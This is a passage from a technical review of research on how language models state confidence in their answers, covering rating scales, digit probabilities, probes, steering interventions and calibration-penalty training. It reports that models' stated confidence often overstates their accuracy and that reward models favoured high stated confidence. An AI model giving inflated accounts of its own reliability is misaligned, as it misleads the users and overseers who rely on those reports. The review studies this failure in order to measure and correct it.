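The choice of threshold may explain part of that advantage. Only the top value exceeds 0.9 on the two shortest scales, while two values exceed it on 0–20 and ten on 0–100. A report of 95 out of 100 counts as high confidence with a threshold of 0.9 but not with one of 0.95. Meta-d′ can therefore change just because the number a model reports most often falls on the other side of the threshold. AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold, so it would better test whether the 0–20 scale draws out more information.

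When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, models still reported numbers near the top, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The middle 90% of GPT-5.2's reports spanned only about 3 points, compared with about 12 on the full scale, so it didn't simply carry over its usual numbers. Using a scale from 20 to 100 made no significant difference.

Models also overused round numbers on scales with few of them. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 whole numbers are multiples of five, yet these made up 58% to 68% of each model's reports. Up to 21% of reports fell clearly outside the permitted range.

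Dai and Wang attribute this preference to how often each number appears in the models' training text. As evidence, they show that when two of the models were about to write a number from 0 to 100, multiples of five held 92% and 94% of the probability among their top candidates. On the 0–20 scale, the figures were 67% and 70%. But a model picks its number using those same probabilities, so the result confirms the preference without explaining where it comes from. Later training could also be responsible.

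A short confidence scale seems to work about as well as a long one. Merdjanovska and colleagues repeated their test with a scale of 0–9 instead of 0–100, and on the film reviews most of Qwen3-32B's reports were 8 or 9. They then measured the average accuracy of the remaining answers as they rejected more and more of the least confident ones. Over the four datasets, this was 0.716 for Qwen3-32B on the 0–9 scale and 0.713 on the 0–100 scale. For Claude, it was 0.773 and 0.771.

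This makes it unlikely that the 0–10 scale alone removed the information from the reports in the planted-error experiment. It also shows a weakness in Goel and colleagues' collapse rate, which counts only reports at the two ends of the scale. A model that reported only 8s and 9s on a 0–10 scale would have a collapse rate of zero.

### Recovering information from the digits

Before a model writes a confidence of 95, it assigns a probability to every digit that could come first, and then to every digit that could come second. The written number keeps only the winners. Merdjanovska and colleagues use the other probabilities as well, by taking the average digit in each position:

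$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens digit} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units digit} = d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95 for two different answers, with these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| | Tens digit | Units digit | Weighted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 9 (70%), 8 (20%), 7 (10%) | 5 (80%), 8 (10%), 0 (10%) | 86.0 + 4.8 = 90.8 |
| Answer B | 9 (97%), 8 (3%) | 5 (90%), 8 (10%) | 89.7 + 5.3 = 95.0 |

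For answer A, the average tens digit is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 7 = 8.6, which contributes 86 points. The average units digit is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 4.8. The written reports for A and B are identical, but B has a higher weighted score.

The calculation is approximate because the probabilities for the units digit apply only after the model has written a 9. They might be different after an 8, and finding out would require running the model again. The method also assumes that each digit is a separate token and requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

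The weighted scores need no extra call. Across the four datasets, Qwen3-32B's written reports took at most 12 distinct values, while the weighted scores took between 630 and 2,227, which allows a much finer choice of cut-off. To reach 98% accuracy on the film reviews, a user would have to reject 39.7% of the answers using the written reports, compared with 28.1% using the weighted scores.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers by their written numbers gives 97.9% accuracy. From the counts in the paper, that means 14 mistakes among the 667 remaining answers, and one fewer mistake would have put accuracy above 98%. The next cut-off rejects another 140 answers that share a single value, 7 of them wrong. Rejecting about 22 of these at random, instead of all 140, would bring the expected accuracy to 98% with only 26% of the answers rejected in total.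 So most of the reduction in rejected answers comes from being able to split a large group of ties, which random rejection can also do.

AUROC is a better measure of the information gained, since splitting ties at random doesn't raise it on average. Over the four datasets, it rose from 0.661 for the written numbers to 0.670 for the weighted scores. Averaging four sampled confidence reports gave 0.678, but took about four times as much computation. A model does seem to lose some information when it writes out a single number, but on these tasks the loss is small, far less than the 0.28 gap between stated confidence and the probe in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but it suggests that most of the missing information is already absent from the digit probabilities.

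### Numbers, words and the option to pass

If stated confidence reflected a stable estimate inside the model, different ways of asking should produce similar rankings. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each of 3,000 questions on facts and mathematics, they asked for confidence in three formats:

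- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA";
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

They had predicted that a stable estimate would give rank correlations of at least 0.60 between formats. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. One reason is that the numbers varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. Of 15,000 reports, 13,121 were 90 or higher.

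Lack of variation doesn't explain everything, though. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above two-thirds. A model that is at least 90% sure should therefore always answer. Yet when the models had stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 26.8% of the time.

The study's one base model, which had no instruction training, used almost only two of the five labels, "CERTAIN" and "NO_IDEA". This closely resembles the binary collapse that Goel and colleagues reported, but with words instead of numbers. Ghosh and colleagues excluded these reports from their analysis and don't give the accuracy at each label, so we can't tell whether the two labels were informative. The result does suggest that a model can collapse to the ends of a scale even when it isn't asked for a number and has had no instruction training.

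The study shows that the formats disagree, but not which one is best at finding wrong answers. It also leaves out free text, where a model can qualify its number. In a pilot that Dai and Wang ran without the instruction to use a whole number, about 8% of replies contained something else, such as the range "85–90". They treated these replies as a problem for their software, though a range may well tell a reader more than the single number a strict format requires.

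### Prompts that break the confidence field

A program can act on a model's stated confidence only if it can find it in the reply. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) checked this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* for small open models, using five datasets and five versions of each prompt. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2% of replies on film reviews, 0.6% on news topics and 4.6% on a test of logical inference. With three other versions, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%. An average over all the versions would look mediocre but usable, hiding the near-total failures.

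Changing the scale can also reduce the number of usable replies. Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) asked five open models for a probability, first from 0.0 to 1.0 and then from 0 to 100. On the second scale, Llama-3-8B often left out the label that marked its confidence, and only 25.9% of its replies were usable. For each of the other four models, at least 99.1% were usable. When an analysis drops so many replies, its results may no longer describe the model's usual behaviour.

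Changing the wording did little to reduce overconfidence in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, the five main models got 16% to 29% of the questions right, but their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal left every model overconfident, and for four of the five it changed the gap by less than 10 points. The models were not consistently overconfident on easier datasets.

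Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that grading software can create apparent failures. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning but graded only the first character of each reply, average accuracy on a set of science questions appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer brought it back to 76%. Such a grading fault would also distort the error rate at each confidence value. Along with cut-off outputs, it could explain Qwen3-4B's low accuracy in thinking mode in the planted-error experiment.

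### Rating an answer that someone else supplies

A model normally rates an answer it has just chosen, so its confidence could reflect having chosen the answer as much as the answer itself. Kim and Kang separated these two influences by writing an answer into the model's reply and letting the model add only the probability. They tested the five models on four sets of questions.

| Answer that the model rates | Average stated confidence |
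|---|---|
| Its own, when right | 0.91 |
| Its own, when wrong | 0.81 |
| The dataset's reference answer | 0.82 |
| Another model's wrong answer | 0.76 |
| The right answer to a different question | 0.18 |

The models gave low confidence ratings to answers that had nothing to do with the question, but they rated plausible wrong answers almost as highly as right ones. The rows cover different sets of questions, so small differences between them mean little. When Kim and Kang compared answers to the same question, the models rated the right one only 0.056 higher on average than another model's wrong answer. The two ratings were equal in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer had the higher rating in 22%.

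The right answer had the higher rating in the remaining 32% of pairs. Counting ties as half, the chance of ranking the right answer first is 0.55, barely better than guessing. The same models' stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.70 when they rated their own answers to different questions. Much of that score may therefore come from telling easy questions from hard ones, as with many of the probes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pairs come from questions that at least one other model got wrong, and the models being tested answered only 23.6% of those questions correctly.

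These results fit Goel and colleagues' suggestion that stated confidence works as a plausibility filter. Stated confidence drops sharply when an answer is of the wrong kind, but hardly at all when the answer is wrong but believable. But the filter isn't binary, since the average ratings for right and wrong answers are well away from both ends of the scale.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. Kim and Kang tested this with questions from TriviaQA, which lists several acceptable forms of each answer. The models gave the main reference form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed, although both were right. They gave that alternative 0.019 less confidence than another model's wrong answer. The main form matched the models' own right answers 77% of the time, compared with 18% for the alternative, so stated confidence may partly reflect how familiar the wording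 is to the model.

The prompt also affects how well token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, so whether they outperform stated confidence can depend on the prompt, even when the answers are the same. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it. After the bare question, the answer's token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the AUROC rose to 0.76. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give a short guess, and the request for a confidence score added almost nothing.

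### Reasoning before the rating

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether letting a model consider alternatives before it answers improves its stated confidence. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, 270 questions on facts and mathematics and set the length of its reasoning. If it tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. After reasoning, the model gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

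| | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts, about 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics, about 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

The factual questions are the cleaner test, because accuracy hardly changed while AUROC rose by 0.18. In mathematics, the model also got many more answers right, so the remaining mistakes may have been of a different kind. Over all the questions, AUROC was 0.56 without reasoning and about 0.85 after 3,400 tokens of reasoning. The model remained overconfident, averaging around 80% confidence on wrong answers and 95% on right ones.

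Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek has no hidden estimate of its confidence and has to create one by writing out alternatives. To support this, they gave its reasoning to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, which estimated how likely each candidate answer was to be the final one. When the reasoning was at full length, the spread of these estimates predicted mistakes about as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did (0.84 against 0.85). So a reader could get most of the useful information from the text, without access to DeepSeek's hidden states.

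The model may have had some information about its likely errors before it began to reason, but been unable to express it as a number until it had written out its doubts. This explains the result as well as the idea that the hidden states lacked the information at first. Podolak and Verma never probed the hidden states, and other researchers have found signals of error in hidden states on similar factual questions. The instructions also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, so some of the improvement may come from that advice and not from the extra length.

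Reasoning doesn't always help. When Merdjanovska and colleagues turned it on for their classification tasks, the AUROC of stated confidence went from 0.661 to 0.659 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.707 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The five most common values still made up about 90% of the reports. The effect may have been small because they didn't force the models to keep reasoning, or because judging the tone of a film review offers few alternatives to consider. Even where reasoning helps, sampling several answers may be a better use of the tokens. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, sampling ten short answers and measuring their disagreement took about as much computation as 200 tokens of reasoning and reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for stated confidence.

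## Interventions inside the model that trace where the stated number comes from

To trace where a model's stated confidence comes from, researchers change a hidden state as the model runs and check whether the stated confidence changes too. If confidence falls when they alter one state but not when they alter its neighbour, the first state probably helps produce the number. Changing the scale or the prompt can show that stated confidence is fragile, but neither these changes nor probes can show its source.

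Intervention experiments in 2026 traced stated confidence to an internal state that forms next to the answer, before the model is asked for a rating. It is less clear whether that state estimates how likely the answer is to be correct or is closer to a readiness to stand by it.

### Confidence stored next to the answer

A model could work out its confidence when someone asks for it, or it could do so while answering and look up the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these two possibilities, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A very short version of their set-up looks like this (the question is invented):

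```
Question: Which city hosted the 1900 Olympics?
Answer: Paris
Rate your confidence in this answer.
Confidence:
```

A language model processes text from left to right, so at the line break after "Paris" it has seen the question and the answer but not the request for a rating. If the hidden state there affects the rating, the model must have computed something relevant to its confidence before the request.

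Kumaran and colleagues altered the hidden state at the line break and at the final colon, where the model is about to write its rating:

| Intervention | At the line break | At the final colon |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 21–25 | Rating rises or falls, most at layers 30–35 |
| Patching: scramble the answer, then restore one original state | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Nearly full recovery after layer 30 |
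| Ablation: replace the state with an average one | Partial disruption, most at layer 25 | Partial disruption after layer 30 |
| Swapping: insert the state from another question | Rating moves toward that question's rating, most at layer 26 | Same effect in later layers |

None of these interventions had an effect at the token just after the line break, so the position clearly matters.

The swap is the most convincing of the four. The state at the line break also carries information about the answer, so overwriting it could change the rating just by disrupting the model's processing. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues also swapped states between questions with similar ratings. The rating changed more than in those swaps, and in the expected direction, when a high-confidence question received the state from a low-confidence one, even though the question and answer in the text stayed the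 same.

They then traced the route by blocking attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's view of the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking the line break's view of the answer changed about 20%, and the effect came six to eight layers earlier. Blocking the colon's direct view of the question and answer did no more than the control. The results suggest this sequence:

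1. In roughly layers 22 to 28, the state at the line break takes in information from the answer.
2. In roughly layers 30 to 36, the state at the colon takes in information from the line break.
3. The remaining layers turn that information into a rating.

This is good evidence that the route exists, but it doesn't show how much of the rating depends on it. Even at its peak, blocking the step from the line break to the colon changed only about one rating in five. With the original prompt, which has more than a hundred tokens between the two positions, blocking it had no more effect than the control. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information then travels through the tokens in between. But those tokens include the request for a rating, so the model could also be evaluating the answer again there. Kumaran and colleagues call the stored value the dominant source of the rating, but these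 figures don't establish that.

They also describe the stored value as a "sophisticated" self-evaluation because it predicts the rating much better than token probabilities do. At layer 40, the state at the line break explained 38.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 10.0% for six measures computed from token probabilities. But whatever else the rating draws on didn't make it better at identifying wrong answers. Its AUROC for correctness was 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer.

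The experiments also depend on variation in the model's ratings, and the model tested used both ends of the confidence scale. The results can't explain why other models give nearly the same rating every time.

### Predicting which errors the model will admit

If a model evaluates its answer before anyone asks, the result might also help it notice mistakes. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions, asked whether each was correct, and then asked for a second answer. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

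They trained probes on the state at the line break and compared them with the best combination of observable measures, such as stated confidence and token probabilities. These are the AUROCs:

| Target | Observable measures | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model accepts its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Whether the model accepts a wrong answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer is right, after a wrong first answer | 0.475 | 0.614 |

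The scores above 0.9 measure how well the probe predicts whether the model will judge its answer correct, not whether the answer is correct. Among wrong answers, a score of 0.958 means that the probe can distinguish the ones the model will call wrong from the ones it will call right. These scores show that the internal state contains more information than the stated confidence does about what the model will say next. They don't show that it contains more information about the model's accuracy, as Kumaran and colleagues conclude.

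The result for changed answers does concern whether answers are correct. Gemma replaced 856 wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. Stated confidence was nearly useless for predicting which ones (AUROC 0.524), and combining it with the other observable measures didn't help. The probe reached a modest 0.614, give or take about 0.04, but the result was stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.774 against 0.568. The result also held after controlling for how reliably the model can recall the answer to each question. So the model's internal state after an answer seems to contain some information about whether the model can correct it, and stated confidence omits that information.

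Interventions gave mixed evidence on how much the model's error detection depends on the state at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues measured error detection with $d'$, the distance in standard deviations between the model's acceptance of right and wrong answers. Scrambling the answer reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring the line-break state brought it back to 0.89. But removing that state had an effect only when they also removed the state at the last token of the answer, which seems to hold much of the same information. At layer 27, removing only the answer's state left $d'$ at 0.82, and removing both left it at 0.31.

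Gemma was also better at rejecting plausible wrong answers it hadn't written. Its $d'$ was 2.57 for those and 1.67 for its own answers. The ability to judge an answer after reading it may therefore depend little on special access to how the model produced it.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

A state that predicts the model's verdict so well may reflect whether the model will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models multiple-choice questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. Stated confidence from the first round helped to predict abstention in the second, even after they controlled for the models' answer probabilities. But it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers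 from wrong ones.

Steering Gemma 3 27B toward high or low confidence also changed how often it abstained. But the steering direction came from cases that differed in the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining. Part of that direction may therefore represent abstention itself, which would make its effect on abstention unsurprising.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared the two links directly. A model answers a question and then, in a separate prompt, rates its confidence. Later it sees its answer again and either commits to it, in which case a fictitious user will see it, or abstains with "I don't know". Nothing in the earlier prompts mentions this choice. For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

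$$\text{decision–truth gap} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The table gives results for four models without extended reasoning on two datasets. The answer probabilities are the models' recalibrated probabilities for the options.

| | Stated confidence (ten classes) | Answer probabilities |
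|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Median decision–truth gap | +0.13 | +0.02 |
| Median AUROC for abstention, shared part removed | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Median AUROC for correctness, shared part removed | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The gap for stated confidence also appeared in reasoning models, where it was positive in 15 of 16 model-dataset pairs, with a median of +0.16.

We should expect a model's stated confidence to predict whether it abstains better than whether it is correct, because the same network produces the rating and the decision, while correctness also depends on facts outside the network. A gap between the two predictions therefore proves little on its own. Kumaran also removed the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities could explain. For example, if a model usually states 80% when its answer probability is 70%, but states 95% on one question with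 that probability, the remainder is +15 points. As the table shows, these remainders still predicted abstention but were no better than chance at predicting correctness.

Kumaran argues that this rules out a simpler account, in which stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of being right. On that account, he says, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither outcome. But his version of the account also has the model abstain whenever its stated confidence falls below a threshold. Write stated confidence as

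$$c = z + e$$

where $z$ is the part that tracks correctness and $e$ is the error in the estimate. If the model commits whenever $c$ is high enough, then $e$ affects the decision too. Removing $z$ leaves $e$, which predicts commitment and doesn't predict correctness. If $z$ and $e$ are independent, follow bell curves of equal width, and the model commits half the time, $e$ alone has an AUROC of 0.83 for the decision and 0.50 for correctness.

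The reported pattern of 0.64 and 0.49 could therefore come from a model that is mistaken about its chance of being right. A model that wrongly puts this chance at 90% will state 90% and commit, without any separate commitment signal. The noisy-estimate account predicts a useless remainder only if the noise arises when the model writes the rating and does not affect the later decision.

Still, the result is discouraging for anyone using the rating to find errors. Stated confidence and the later decision share something that answer probabilities don't capture, but that shared factor doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

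Kumaran found a similar pattern inside Gemma 4 31B. A probe of the model's state just after it answered, before it saw the prompt about committing, predicted its later decision about whether to commit with an AUROC of 0.94. The best probe for correctness reached about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the scores were only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, so most of the decision signal formed with the answer.

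He also steered the model along a direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with a direction for answer probabilities. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already rarely abstained. In Gemma 3 27B, the two directions overlapped too much to separate (a cosine of about 0.80), so this causal result comes from one model.

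### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar's results suggest instead that stated confidence doesn't draw on the model's estimate of its accuracy. They had Qwen2.5-7B solve each problem 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked to rate a problem without solving it. The probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Their weight vectors were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer, which Miao and Ungar interpret as two separate signals.

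A cosine that small is unremarkable in a space with so many dimensions. The hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions has a typical size of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx 0.017$$

Nor does a cosine of zero mean that the two probes make unrelated predictions. If $\mathbf{w}_a$ and $\mathbf{w}_c$ are the weights for accuracy and confidence, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the hidden states, the correlation between the predictions is

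$$\frac{\mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_c}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}_a^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_a)(\mathbf{w}_c^{\top}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_c)}}$$

Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the hidden state and the other reads only the second. Their weights are exactly orthogonal, but if those two numbers have a correlation of 0.8, the probes' predictions do too.

The result also depends on how the directions are calculated. Miao and Ungar also calculated them as differences between average hidden states, for example by subtracting the average for low stated confidence from the average for high. The cosine between the accuracy and confidence directions then reached +0.26, more than 15 times the typical random value.

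Better evidence comes from an appendix experiment that removed whole sets of directions. Removing the ten best directions for accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explained variation, while removing the ten best directions for confidence left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. The most closely related combinations from the two sets had a correlation of up to 0.40. The signals are therefore mostly separate, with some overlap.

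Even this separation may not explain much. If a model's stated confidence barely tracks its accuracy, a probe that predicts stated confidence well and a probe that predicts accuracy well must make largely different predictions. The geometric separation would then be another description of the poor stated confidence, not its cause.

Miao and Ungar also report that the two directions opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63, when they prompted the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem together. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and attribute it to the work of solving the problem. But they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so no written reasoning could have interfered. The request for the rating also comes first in their printed prompt. The wording of the prompt could have changed the directions,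 or the model may process a problem differently when a request to solve it follows.

### Steering the report to match a probe

Miao and Ungar used the two directions to correct stated confidence in two stages. First, the accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of success from the hidden state at the end of the question. Then they steer the model so that its stated confidence matches the prediction, choosing the steering strength from tests on other questions. On mathematics problems, a strength of −0.5 lowered Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 64.7% to 51.4%, so they would use a strength of about −0.5 when the probe predicts 51%.

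The repair reduced calibration error on mathematics problems for all three models (ECE is in percentage points here):

| Model | ECE before steering | ECE after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 |

(Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, but their figures give a range from about 3.4 to 10.6.)

Steering clearly controls the stated number. But the model still doesn't pass its own accuracy estimate to its report, because the probe and the researchers' table of steering strengths do that. Someone with the access this method needs could skip the steering and show users the probe's prediction. The method also averages 50 ratings for each question, which would take a lot of compute in practice.

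### A circuit that raises confidence in wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network that push the rating up when an answer is wrong. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had answered incorrectly and replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one, changing nothing else. They measured the effect by comparing the scores the model gave to the first tokens of six high ratings, such as 90, and six low ones, such as 10. Then they searched for the connections responsible for the change.

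About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, accounted for most of the effect. Removing them reduced the model's preference for high ratings by 74% to 79%. The parts that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers. Eight of the ten highest-ranked parts were the same across three sets of questions for Qwen, and seven were the same for Llama.

Zhao and colleagues searched only among questions where the model's confidence dropped sharply when they inserted the right answer in place of its own wrong one. This complicates the interpretation, because such a search could easily find whatever makes a model favour its own answer, or a familiar wording, over another. In further controls, the circuit responded to whichever answer was in place, largely regardless of whether it was right, so it may raise confidence in right answers too.

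They then suppressed the ten highest-ranked parts across all questions. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, replacing their activations with fixed averages reduced Llama's ECE from 0.570 to 0.018, but this may have done little more than lower every rating to about the model's average accuracy. The Brier score was 0.161, and a model that gets 20% of questions right and states 20% every time would have a Brier score of 0.160 and an ECE of zero. A milder intervention, which subtracted half of the overconfidence direction, gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so it probably preserved more of the difference between the ratings for right and wrong answers. We can't tell how much without an AUROC for the adjusted ratings.

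Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, also improved calibration by switching off a few attention heads, but they measured answer probabilities, not stated confidence.

### A lossy readout or a report of commitment

These findings have two competing explanations. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* treats the work on stored confidence, separate directions and the overconfidence circuit as evidence of a failed readout, in which the model has a good signal of its errors but loses much of it when producing the stated number. On the commitment account, the stated number may report the internal state quite well, but that state reflects whether the model will stand by its answer.

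One way to choose between these explanations is to measure how much information about correctness the hidden states contain. If the readout is failing, they should contain much more than the model's outputs do. They did in Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions, where the best probe had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.554 for stated confidence and 0.701 for a measure based on token probabilities. But in Gemma 4 31B, the correctness probe scored 0.66, about the same as stated confidence and answer probabilities combined, so the probed state contained little information that the outputs lacked.

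The type of question may account for part of this difference. Familiarity is a useful shortcut for probes on trivia questions, but it is less useful in Kumaran's test, which used four-option questions from a uniformly difficult set. Each explanation might be right for different tasks.

The commitment account also doesn't easily explain the results from Ghosh and colleagues, whose models often declined to answer a question after stating high confidence. The conflict is indirect, because those models were much smaller than Kumaran's and chose whether to answer without first seeing their answer again. Still, the results suggest that the link between stated confidence and commitment depends on the model or the set-up.

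The right fix also depends on which explanation is correct. If the model has an error signal but fails to use it when stating its confidence, the signal needs a better connection to the stated number. If the number instead comes from an internal state that tracks commitment to the answer, that state itself would have to change, probably through further training.

A more direct test would change the penalty for a wrong answer before the model rates its confidence. A higher penalty should make the model less ready to commit, but it doesn't change the chance that an answer already given is right. A drop in the rating would therefore support the commitment account. If the rating stayed the same while the model abstained more often, it would look more like an estimate, even if a poor one, of the chance that the answer is right.

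## Training experiments that try to make models report what they encode

If a model's hidden states carry information about errors that its stated confidence leaves out, further training might close the gap. The results can also help explain why the gap exists. If changing the training objective makes the model's reports informative, the model may already have had the information but lacked an incentive or a working way to report it. But training can also add information, because every example marked right or wrong teaches the model something about where it fails. Success with a very small change is therefore better evidence than success with long training that the model was failing to report information it already had.

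### What the reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, a model samples outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, its average reward is $p$ whatever confidence $q$ the model states, so this reward does not train the model to make $q$ match $p$.

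Now subtract a penalty of $(q - z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = p$, so the best report is the true probability. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right:

- Stating 0.95 costs 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625 on average.
- Stating 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

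The best confidence for a model to report depends on how well it can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model with no error signal would do best to state its overall accuracy every time, which would give it a low ECE but an AUROC no better than chance. A rise in AUROC is therefore better evidence than a fall in ECE that training has made a model report an error signal.

Chat models often get their reward from a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Leng and colleagues reported in 2024 that reward models favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer. Suppose this preference adds a bonus of $bq$ to the reward, where $q$ is the stated confidence. Without a penalty, the best report is always 100%. With the squared-error penalty, the best report is $p + b/2$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. If $b = 0.4$, a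 model with a 60% chance of being correct would maximise its expected reward by reporting 80%. To counter this preference, Leng and colleagues included confidence scores in the reward model's training. Later researchers put the penalty into the training objective, either in reinforcement learning or, as in *ConfTuner* (2025), in ordinary fine-tuning on the tokens that express confidence.

### Reinforcement learning with a calibration penalty

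Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The first term is needed because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, an honestly rated answer scores $p^2$ on average, which is 0.36 for our 60% answer and zero for the sure mistake. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest reports, but under it the 60% answer would score about −0.07 on average, so the sure mistake would score higher.

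The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The middle three rows of the table below show three ways of scoring the same answers.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | AUROC, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Stated confidence, rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
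| Token probability of those answers | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier trained on those answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, trained with the penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness behaved as if it stated 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate. The token probabilities of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about correctness that was missing from its stated confidence. With the penalty, stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers about as well as those token probabilities had, and accuracy fell by one point. These results fit an explanation based on incentives.

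The recovered information is modest, though. The trained model's Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.235 a model would get by stating 62% on every question. Damani and colleagues had also removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model could therefore have learned to lower its confidence when a paragraph was missing, which is sensible but doesn't require detecting a mistake in the reasoning.

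The trained model was also instructed to write an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, but most of the improvement came from the reward. The same instruction lowered the ECE of the model rewarded only for correctness by only 0.03, from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the penalty still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. On unfamiliar tasks the results remained poor in absolute terms, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

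### Why reports stay bunched under a good incentive

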